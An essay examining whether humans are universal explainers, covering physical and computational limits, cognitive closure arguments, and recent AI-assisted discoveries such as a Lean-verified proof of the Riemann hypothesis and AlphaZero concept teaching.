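In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed and memory of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. The maximum speed depends on the computer's energy. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* takes at least π*ħ*/2*E* to change into a distinguishably different state, so a computer can perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations per second. If it could use all the energy in its mass, *E* = *mc*² would be about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and the limit would be 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total. The maximum memory depends on the number of states the matter can be in, and Lloyd estimates it at 2.13 × 10³¹ bits.

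Nobody is likely to build this machine. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, and correcting its errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform only about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, and he doesn't promise that engineers will reach even that. Still, Deutsch is right that technology can add much more speed and memory.

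### Replacing a search with knowledge

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 60 cities, the salesman can start anywhere and visit the other 59 in 59! orders. This counts each route twice, once in each direction, so there are 59!/2, or about 7 × 10⁷⁹, different tours. If Lloyd's computer could check one tour per operation, checking them all would take about 4 × 10²¹ years. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at the same limit, would finish in about six hours, but with ten more cities it would need some 800 trillion years. Lloyd estimated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the whole universe can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began, far fewer than the roughly 8 × 10¹³⁵ tours through 90 cities.

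Between December 2024 and March 2025, a team found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no other order would be even a second faster. The number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. The university's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a desktop computer solved a tour of 383 mountains in 0.88 seconds. Newspapers nonetheless often conclude that such problems are hopeless. The Washington Post once estimated that a laptop would need 1,000 years to solve a tour of 22 cities.

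The programs start with an easier problem instead of listing every tour. In this problem the salesman may split into fractions that take different routes, as long as the fractions arriving at each city add up to one and so do the fractions leaving it. A computer can quickly find the shortest arrangement of this kind. Its length is a lower limit on the length of the best real tour, because every real tour also meets these conditions. If the arrangement isn't a real tour, the program adds a condition that it breaks and every real tour satisfies, then solves the problem again. The lower limit rises until it equals the length of a tour that the program has already found. By then, as *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) explains, the program has either examined or ruled out every tour that could have been shorter.

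Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives a simpler example of knowledge replacing search. No one can put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. If given this problem as a formula, standard logic-solving programs of the time would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Anyone who counts the pigeons and the holes can see why no arrangement works. The number of possibilities is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is to understand, since a problem with a huge number of them can have a short explanation.

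Knowledge hasn't made the travelling salesman problem easy in general, though. On random maps of *n* cities, the leading exact solver's median running time grows in proportion to 1.24^√*n*, according to results cited in *Solving the Clustered Traveling Salesman Problem via TSP methods* (2020). By that formula, going from 2,500 cities to 10,000 multiplies the median time by about 47,000. Running times also vary a lot from map to map. In tests reported in *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2018), the solver finished every standard benchmark of under 1,000 cities within a minute, but one run on a map of 1,817 cities took nearly 16 hours.

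Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Nobody has found an efficient method for the travelling salesman problem or proved that there isn't one. An efficient method would give efficient methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists.

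In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on boards of any size, with more pieces on larger boards and no limit on the number of moves. They proved that any method for deciding who can force a win takes, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. The theorem is about growth, so it doesn't apply to the ordinary board, and some positions on larger boards can still be solved quickly. But no one will ever find a method that is quick for every position. Someone could understand the rules of chess and the theorem perfectly and still be unable to find out, in any practical amount of time, whether White can force a win from a particular position on a large board.

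### Questions that no program can settle

Turing found a stricter limit in 1936. Suppose a program H could take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether that program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts for it. H is therefore wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

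The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single method can determine for every program whether it will stop, however much speed or memory is available. People can still understand particular programs. For example, a program could search for positive whole numbers satisfying *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* with *n* greater than 2, and stop when it finds some. For centuries nobody knew whether such a program would stop. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s showed that it never will, which nobody could have learned by running it.

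Deutsch's maxim that problems are soluble may be compatible with undecidability. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he uses "soluble" to mean that the right knowledge would solve them. Turing's proof is such knowledge for anyone deciding whether to keep looking for H, because it explains why every attempt must fail. It also leaves people free to work on the cases they care about. But it doesn't answer the countless yes-or-no questions that H was supposed to answer, so the maxim is plausible only if Deutsch doesn't count each of those as a problem.

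### Facts with no shorter explanation

Some facts are hard to explain because nothing simpler underlies them. Mathematicians measure this in a string of bits by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives the example of a string of a trillion zeroes, which a few lines of code can print.

Most strings have no such shortcut, and counting proves it. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. Shortening one by more than 10 bits requires a program of at most *n* − 11 bits that prints it. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ programs that short, which is fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20.

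If someone tosses a fair coin a million times, the record will almost certainly be a string of this kind. People can explain why coins are unpredictable and why about half the tosses came up heads. But they can do little better to account for the exact sequence than repeat it, and repeating it does not explain it. An alien or an AGI could do no better. This does not rule out universal explainers, because they only have to understand what has an explanation.

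Mathematics has such facts too. If a program's bits are chosen by tossing a coin, the probability that the program eventually stops is a definite number, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin named Omega and describes in *Meta Math!*. Anyone who knew the first *n* binary digits of Omega could work out which programs of up to *n* bits eventually stop. They would run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that stopped, until the total reached the digits they knew. Any program of up to *n* bits still running then would never stop, because stopping would push the total too high. Therefore, no program much shorter than *n* bits can print those digits, and a set of axioms can establish only about as many digits of Omega as the axioms contain bits. Beyond that point, a mathematician could only add each digit as a new assumption.

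The counting argument also implies that, however much memory a mind has, there are strings whose shortest description won't fit into it. If some of these long descriptions are explanations of things worth understanding, a larger mind could hold explanations that a smaller one couldn't. The argument doesn't show that any of them are, since nearly all the strings it counts look random.

### The giant lookup table

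Aaronson argues that claims about what minds and machines can do must take into account how much time and memory the tasks require. He supposes, generously, that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. Someone could then, in theory, write a table of every possible conversation up to that length, with the replies that a particular person would give. A machine that looked up the replies would pass as that person. The table would be far too big for the observable universe but still finite, so a computer can in principle carry on any human conversation. Critics who believe that no machine could do so must therefore argue that it would need too much time or memory, or that nobody could write the program.

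The table is equally a problem for people who defend machine understanding by saying that a computer could "in principle" do whatever a person does. Such a table would perfectly answer questions about what the seasons would be like if the Earth's axis were upright, but only because someone had stored the answers. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) objects that code which mostly "computes, rather than solves" is irrelevant to the philosophy of mind. That is a good reason to disregard the table, but it is hard to distinguish solving from looking up without mentioning size, so the objection ends up close to Aaronson's position.

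A small program that gave the same replies couldn't have stored them all, so to explain how it worked we would have to suppose that it represented concepts and reasoned with them. Several critics of Searle's Chinese room have argued this way. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting, but he doesn't commit himself to the view that compactness makes the difference between having a mind and not having one.

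Time matters even for simple knowledge. Most people can work out that 43 × 37 = 1,591, for instance as 40² − 3². Far fewer can name the prime factors of 1,591, although both tasks involve the same fact. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. The same condition belongs in any test of understanding that uses "what if" questions, because someone who needed 10²¹ years to work out what would happen if the Earth's axis were not tilted would not understand the seasons.

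Aaronson also reports a suggestion by the mathematician Gil Kalai that is relevant to Deutsch's belief that only the right program is missing. A small, fast program that converses like a person might exist, but finding it might require exponential resources. In that case people could never write it, even though the laws of physics allow it. Evolution produced human brains, so at least one search has succeeded. Aaronson points out that complexity theorists are far from being able to calculate whether four billion years was a reasonable time for that search.

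### An ideal learner that nobody can build

Legg and Hutter tried to define an intelligence that is universal in a precise sense. In their set-up, an agent π receives observations and rewards from an environment μ and responds with actions. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

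where the sum runs over every computable environment and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low because it can do nothing but play chess.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance over many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, reports a more damaging problem. The value of *K* depends on the computer chosen to run the programs, and a suitable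 choice can make any agent count as optimal.

Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by simplicity, works through all possible futures and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can program it, because nobody can compute *K*. Finding the shortest program that prints a string requires knowing which of the shorter candidates eventually stop, which is the halting problem again. Even if *K* were available, calculating the possible futures would take far too long. The measure itself is "only asymptotically computable" (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*), so practical tests have to approximate it.

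Υ measures how well an agent gets reward, which it can often do by predicting well without explaining anything. AIXI is still a useful comparison for Deutsch's idea, because it starts with every hypothesis and never has to think of one. A finite mind has to come up with its hypotheses and can consider only a few. Two finite minds could therefore spend their whole existence considering different hypotheses, even if both have the same unlimited range in principle.

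### What a device cannot know about its own universe

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert found limits on inference that hold whatever the laws of physics are. His "inference device" can be a computer, a measuring instrument or a scientist who uses either. It starts from a chosen set-up and ends with a conclusion of yes or no. It can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some set-up guarantees that it correctly concludes whether the quantity has that value.

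The device is part of the universe, so its conclusions are too. Suppose it is asked whether its conclusion will be "no". If it concludes "yes", the right answer was "no", and if it concludes "no", the right answer was "yes". Every device therefore has at least one question that it cannot be sure of getting right. More computing power doesn't help, nor does waiting until after the event or entering the correct answer beforehand. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could predict the whole future from complete knowledge of the present. Wolpert concludes that, in this limited sense, Laplace was wrong even about a deterministic universe.

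Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot each infer the other's conclusion if people can set them up independently. If they could, someone could set the first to agree with the second and the second to disagree with the first, and both would succeed, which is a contradiction. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) derives such results by extending the paradox of the Cretan who says that all Cretans are liars.

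These limits only slightly weaken the idea of a universal explainer. They rule out infallible answers, but Deutsch has never claimed that people are infallible. For any single quantity, Wolpert's mathematics also allows a device that infers it, so one device may be able to infer what another cannot. And a device that cannot predict its own conclusion could still understand why it can't by following the argument in the last two paragraphs.

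### When more becomes different

Deutsch's general answer is that limits of this sort apply to everyone. He told Naval that aliens could have computers that are faster and have more memory than ours, "but that's it". His argument could be made stronger for the hardest problems, where even much better hardware helps very little. A computer that checks a billion routes a second can check every round trip through 16 cities within an hour, but one a million times faster could manage only 21 cities. A better method can help far more, and methods are knowledge that one mind can teach another.

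Limits on memory are harder to dismiss, because a mathematician can keep a long proof on paper but has to hold in her head whatever she needs to see at once. People get around this by learning to treat a complicated idea as a single step, as students do with long division once they stop thinking about how it works. If people can break every explanation into steps small enough for a human brain, extra memory only saves time. But if there is an explanation they cannot break up this way, a large enough mind could understand it and an unaided human could not, which would be a difference in kind. No one has yet shown whether such an explanation exists.

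Deutsch would reply that the human could add more memory. That may work, but it changes the claim, because the universal explainer is then a person together with whatever hardware people can learn to think with. In the 1990s, Deutsch himself treated a large enough difference in resources as a difference in kind, reserving the word "universal" for computers that can imitate any other computer without impracticably large resources. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum computer, but apparently only by taking exponentially more steps, so by this standard it isn't universal. If minds have to meet the same standard, Deutsch would have to show that people can reach every explanation with a practicable amount of time and memory, not just with unlimited time, and his argument from physics doesn't show that.

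## Whether some ideas are closed to some minds

A mind with unlimited time and memory could still lack the concepts needed to understand some true theory. Philosophers call this supposed limitation cognitive closure. If people have it, an artificial system built differently might understand things that no person could, a possibility Deutsch denies.

### The case for closure

In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people have the mental means to tackle even if they haven't solved them, from mysteries, which are beyond those means. His best-known illustration is that rats can learn many mazes, but no rat could learn one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered junction (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on). A rat might memorize the first few turns, but it would still be lost at junction 13 because it has no concept of a prime number and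 can't acquire one through practice.

Chomsky has a biological reason for expecting people to have limits too. The genes that make a human embryo grow arms also stop it growing wings, and an embryo free of all such constraints wouldn't grow into anything in particular. He thinks minds develop in a similar way. Children learn to talk from patchy evidence, and scientists sometimes find a good theory from very little data, because human nature limits the range of guesses they make. If the truth about some subject falls outside that range, people will not guess it.

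The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), where he called a mind "epistemically bounded" if its structure limits what it can come to know. He pointed out that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one theory of the mind. The classical empiricists gave the mind hardly any inborn structure, yet on their view it could think only about what it could assemble from sensations.

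The usual definition of closure comes from Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys may be closed to a theory that people can understand, and the things a theory describes are just as real even if some minds are closed to it.

McGinn's main example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how the brain produces experience. People can look for P by introspection, which acquaints them with their experiences but not with their neurons. They can also study the brain through the senses, which show them the shapes, positions and movements of things in space. McGinn thinks that whatever scientists infer from these observations will be of the same spatial kind. Since he thinks neither method can identify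 P, he concludes that P is closed to us, though some other creature might find it unremarkable.

The step about inference is the doubtful one, because physicists have inferred things very unlike anything they observe. Quantum theory, for instance, describes two particles with a single function on a six-dimensional space, and nobody has observed such a space.

Martin Rees made his case partly as an answer to Deutsch, in an essay in the magazine Aeon (2017). He accepts that computers can in principle compute any process but denies that computing something amounts to comprehending it. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that comes from a one-line rule: start at zero, keep replacing *z* with *z*² + *c*, and colour the point *c* black if the results never grow without limit. A basic computer can draw the shape, but no one who knows only the rule can picture it as they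 would picture a circle. Rees is right about this distinction, as the clerk with the alien physicist's program showed, but the Mandelbrot set is a weak example of it. A mathematician who can't picture the shape can still prove things about it and work out what happens if the rule changes, and most people would call that understanding.

### Ants, apes and quality superintelligence

In a popular version of the argument, advanced machines will be to us as we are to ants. Nick Bostrom gives a more careful version in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine might outdo people just by being faster, or by combining the work of many minds. Bostrom distinguishes these from "quality superintelligence", a mind at least as fast as ours and vastly better in quality. The gap might be as large as the one between human intelligence and that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

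Bostrom also argues from differences among people, such as the fact that someone with congenital amusia can be very clever and still unable to recognize a simple tune. A mind with plenty of general ability can therefore lack a specific talent, and Bostrom infers that there may be useful talents that no human has. That seems likely. But a person with amusia can learn from a measuring instrument that two notes a fifth apart have frequencies in the ratio 3 to 2, and can master the theory of harmony that way, though without the experience or ease of someone who hears music normally.

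Bostrom distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by building something else that does it. He concedes that if people can build a superintelligence, whatever it can achieve is within their indirect reach. Ants have no such indirect reach, so his position is closer to Deutsch's than the comparison with ants suggests. But people who solve a problem indirectly may still not understand the solution.

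### Representing a theory and finding it natural

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn has not shown that people cannot represent the true theory at all. In their view, his argument makes it plausible only that people would find such a theory psychologically unnatural or unsatisfying.

The history of gravity, which Chomsky also uses as an example, shows the difference. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space. Chomsky concludes that after Newton, scientists stopped asking for an intelligible world and settled for intelligible theories. He may be right, but schoolchildren now learn Newton's law, and engineers can calculate what would happen to a satellite if the Earth were twice as heavy. People could represent the theory even while they found it counterintuitive. Vlerick and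 Boudry's point doesn't settle everything, because someone can also represent a theory without understanding it, for example by reciting it. But it does mean that being baffled by an idea is poor evidence that the idea is closed to us.

Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, finds two confusions in the arguments of Chomsky, Fodor and McGinn. The first is between how a mind represents things and which things it can represent. A bat locates a wall by echoes and a person locates it by sight. Each is limited to its own format, but both represent the same wall. The second is between a mind working alone and a mind with help.

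A claim about human limits has to take into account writing, algebra, telescopes and other people, which all extend what one brain can do. In the prime-number maze, few people could work out in their heads whether to turn right at junction 1,000,003. With a pencil, they could divide 1,000,003 by each of the 168 primes below 1,000, find that none goes in exactly, and know to turn right. The same reply can be made to Chomsky's embryo analogy, since people built aircraft even though they never grew wings.

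### Whether language changes the comparison

Nobody has ever explained anything to an ant, but a person who failed to spot the pattern in the maze could learn it from one sentence, and then solve mazes built on square numbers or on primes that end in 7. Daniel Dennett made a related point against the closure argument in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He observed that a monkey isn't baffled by the questions it can't answer, because it can't understand them either. People can at least ask how a brain produces consciousness.

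Language allows infinitely many sentences, but this doesn't guarantee that people can say everything. First-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", also has infinitely many sentences, including one for each number *n* that means "at least *n* things exist". Yet none of its sentences means "there are finitely many things". Suppose one did, and call it F. Any finite selection from the list F, "at least one thing exists", "at least two things exist" and so on could be true together in a large enough finite world. The compactness theorem, a basic result about first-order logic, then implies that the whole list could be true together. But such a world would contain finitely many things and also more than any finite number of things, which is impossible, so F cannot exist.

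A creature that thought only in first-order sentences, then, could have an unlimited number of thoughts and still be unable to grasp some ideas. People found this gap, proved it exists, and wrote richer systems that fill it. This is the best reason to think human language differs in kind from a fixed code, because it shows that speakers can notice what their language lacks and add to it.

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that learning a concept means guessing what it applies to and then confirming the guess, and that nobody can make the guess without already being able to represent the concept. If he is right, the basic concepts a mind starts with fix what it can ever express, and learning cannot add to that. This is especially awkward for Deutsch, who also thinks that people learn by guessing.

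Even on Fodor's view, a fixed range of ideas could be enormous. Mathematicians can build almost their whole subject from first-order logic plus one relation, "is a member of". Zero is the set with no members, one is the set whose only member is zero, two is the set containing zero and one, and so on. A set is finite if its members pair off exactly with the members of one of these numbers. Further definitions give functions, prime numbers and curved spaces. If adding one relation to logic is enough to express all this, the concepts people are born with might be enough to express every true theory.

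Nobody has shown that any ideas are closed to human minds. Comparing us to ants, which cannot understand human ideas, doesn't show it, because ants lack the abilities that let people extend their thinking. The comparison therefore gives no reason to expect a similar gap between us and some greater mind. Deutsch concludes that no such gap exists, but this goes further than the evidence, since a species could have open-ended language and still find some explanations too long or too strange to understand. Machines now solve some problems before people do, which makes it possible to examine some candidates for such explanations.

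### What grandmasters learned from a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. It is therefore a better place to look for unfamiliar ideas than a language model, which learns from human writing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to some of the world's best players.

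AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, given by another list, *v*. The quantity *v* · *z*, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, then measures how strongly the concept is present. To find useful directions, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a *v* such that *v* · *z*⁺ is greater than *v* · *z*⁻ whenever *z*⁺ comes from a chosen line and *z*⁻ from a rejected alternative. Among these, they preferred simpler directions, with most entries at or near zero.

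Many directions found this way would be useless, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept. If it then found the stronger version's moves in new positions, they counted the concept as teachable. They kept only teachable concepts that they could also reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which they took as a sign that the idea was new to people.

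Four top grandmasters each solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's preferred play in them, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. No one gave them a definition or a name for the concepts. All four did better after the teaching.

Four players is a very small sample, and people often improve at a kind of puzzle just by practicing. A player can also choose the right move by recognizing a pattern without knowing why it works. In Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a book excerpt by the reporter Grace Huckins, the players' comments suggest that they grasped some of the ideas explicitly, but it is hard to judge how completely.

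The filter limits the conclusion even more than the small sample does. Schut and colleagues write that AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", but they tested people only on concepts that a weaker program had already learned from examples. If AlphaZero has ideas that no grandmaster could absorb, the filter would probably have removed them before any grandmaster saw them. The study is good evidence that people can learn some of what a machine discovered without human help, but it doesn't test whether they can learn the rest.

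### A proof that people have checked but not understood

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians estimate the number of primes up to *x* with a smooth formula called the logarithmic integral. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by more than √*x* × ln *x* / 8π, for any *x* from 2,657 upwards. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the formula misses by at most 1.1 million there. (It actually misses by about 38,000.)

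On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He wrote no accompanying paper. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several separately written checkers then accepted every step, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. In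 *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running the checks himself at the University of Waterloo. The theorems depend on 1,484,729 definitions and earlier results, and on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

People know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they know much less about why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. There is a written version, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts it at some 60,000 pages. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000, which he later called a joke.

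Mathematicians do know something about the strategy. The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related question about equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* roots, counting repeats. If a polynomial has each of *N* points as a root repeated *m* times, then *mN* is at most *D*, so there are at most *D*/*m* points, and a larger *m* gives a tighter limit. Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated roots, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof gets a substitute for repetition from a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* links, or about a million when *X* is a trillion.

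The last paragraph gives readers a hint of how the proof works, but not enough to prove anything with it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked this proof as the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results. After a very early look, he thought it used the full power of modern work in two large and difficult fields, arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program. He expected people to need some time to digest it, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author.

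People soon began digesting the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, someone would need 16 years to read the first version and less than four weeks to read the second, though the second has denser lines. Sernau's group also made a "readable edition" about four times as long as the compact one, so, as with Wei's forest fire, the shortest account isn't the clearest.

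Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, and it grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and works through the simplest case in full. It reduces the general inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof.

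De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians have always wanted more from a proof than certainty. A proof should be something people can grasp and share, so that anyone with the training can see that the theorem is true and use the proof's ideas in other work. On this view, the Lean files fall short. That fairly describes what is missing in late 2026, but "empty" is too strong. Many mathematics papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions are now theorems whether or not anyone can explain the proof.

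A proof can also be readable without being correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which was written without AI and appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Torres also summarizes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the written proof of OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the Lean proof. A person could therefore study the written proof carefully and still not learn why the Lean proof works.

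None of this is good evidence for closure. The Lean library depends directly only on Mathlib, so every definition in it eventually unfolds into definitions that people already use. Zador, who notes that he is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Claude also learned its mathematics from human writing, so it isn't surprising that its proof uses human concepts. The proof is difficult because it is long and combines many specialities, and few people know all of them. If mathematicians still had nothing better than the Lean code after fifty years of trying, the case for a limit would be much stronger than it is after two weeks.

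### How people digest what machines find

Three months before the Riemann proof, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. He describes solving a problem in stages: someone produces a proof, someone verifies it, the author explains it clearly, other mathematicians absorb it into their work, and finally the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has sped up the early stages far more than the late ones. Tao regards the last stage as the slowest and the most valuable.

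He doesn't think better writing by AI will be enough. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn from these where to slow down. A machine can remove these traces and make the crucial step look as easy as the routine ones, so the text is hard to learn from even though it is pleasant to read.

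Some machine results are short enough to take in at once. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that send each point to a new one by polynomial formulas, such as (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*). The map (*x*, *y*) → (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes this one. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around each point, and here it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map undoes the original. On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions for which this is false. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports an independent check of the map and notes that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

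A student can check a counterexample like this by working out the determinant, seeing that it is constant, and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The next day, Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. He remarked that the example was extremely quick to verify and most unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search, which suggests that it has some structure to find. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen showed that some simple properties account for which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but they could not explain the coefficients. So people can easily verify the counterexample, but so far they can only partly explain why it has the form it does.

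If people could improve on what a machine had found, that would be a stronger sign of understanding. People can sometimes simplify a proof just by tidying it, but to strengthen one they usually need to know which parts the result depends on and how far those parts can be extended.

Physics may be a harder case than mathematics. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects that computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. Newsroom America reports that he calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. An unexplained result is also riskier in physics, because a physical prediction can fail when conditions change, whereas a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis would hold even if no one understood it.

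Krenn proposes tools, possibly AI systems, that would break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to understand. Been Kim, one of the researchers on the AlphaZero study, borrows the idea of a "zone of proximal development" from teaching. It is the range of things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. This approach worked to some extent for grandmasters, who could practise on puzzles. Science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and scientists would hardly be satisfied with a knack they couldn't explain to colleagues.

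Krenn's remedy can work only if the solutions can be divided into parts that people can understand separately. Proofs usually can, because a mathematician can use a lemma without remembering how anyone proved it. That is why Rubinstein could reduce a huge argument to thirteen statements that people can study one at a time. A neural network that predicts how a material will behave contains a great many numbers that all affect the answer, and no lemmas. Researchers would first have to use the tools to find out whether the network can be divided at all.

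## Objections from meaning, consciousness and mathematical insight

Some philosophers hold that no program could understand anything, however good its results. They would say that Claude doesn't understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians complain that no person yet understands either. Most of these philosophers are willing to suppose that a machine could match everything people say and do. They accept that such a machine might produce every explanation that people can, but think it would not understand those explanations as people do. An older and more ambitious argument, based on a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, would show, if it worked, that people can discover truths that no program can.

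### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Anyone who has been to a restaurant can answer the question of whether he ate the hamburger, although the answer isn't in the story. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

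Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that programs that answer questions about stories understand nothing. He imagines himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are stories and questions, yet his replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

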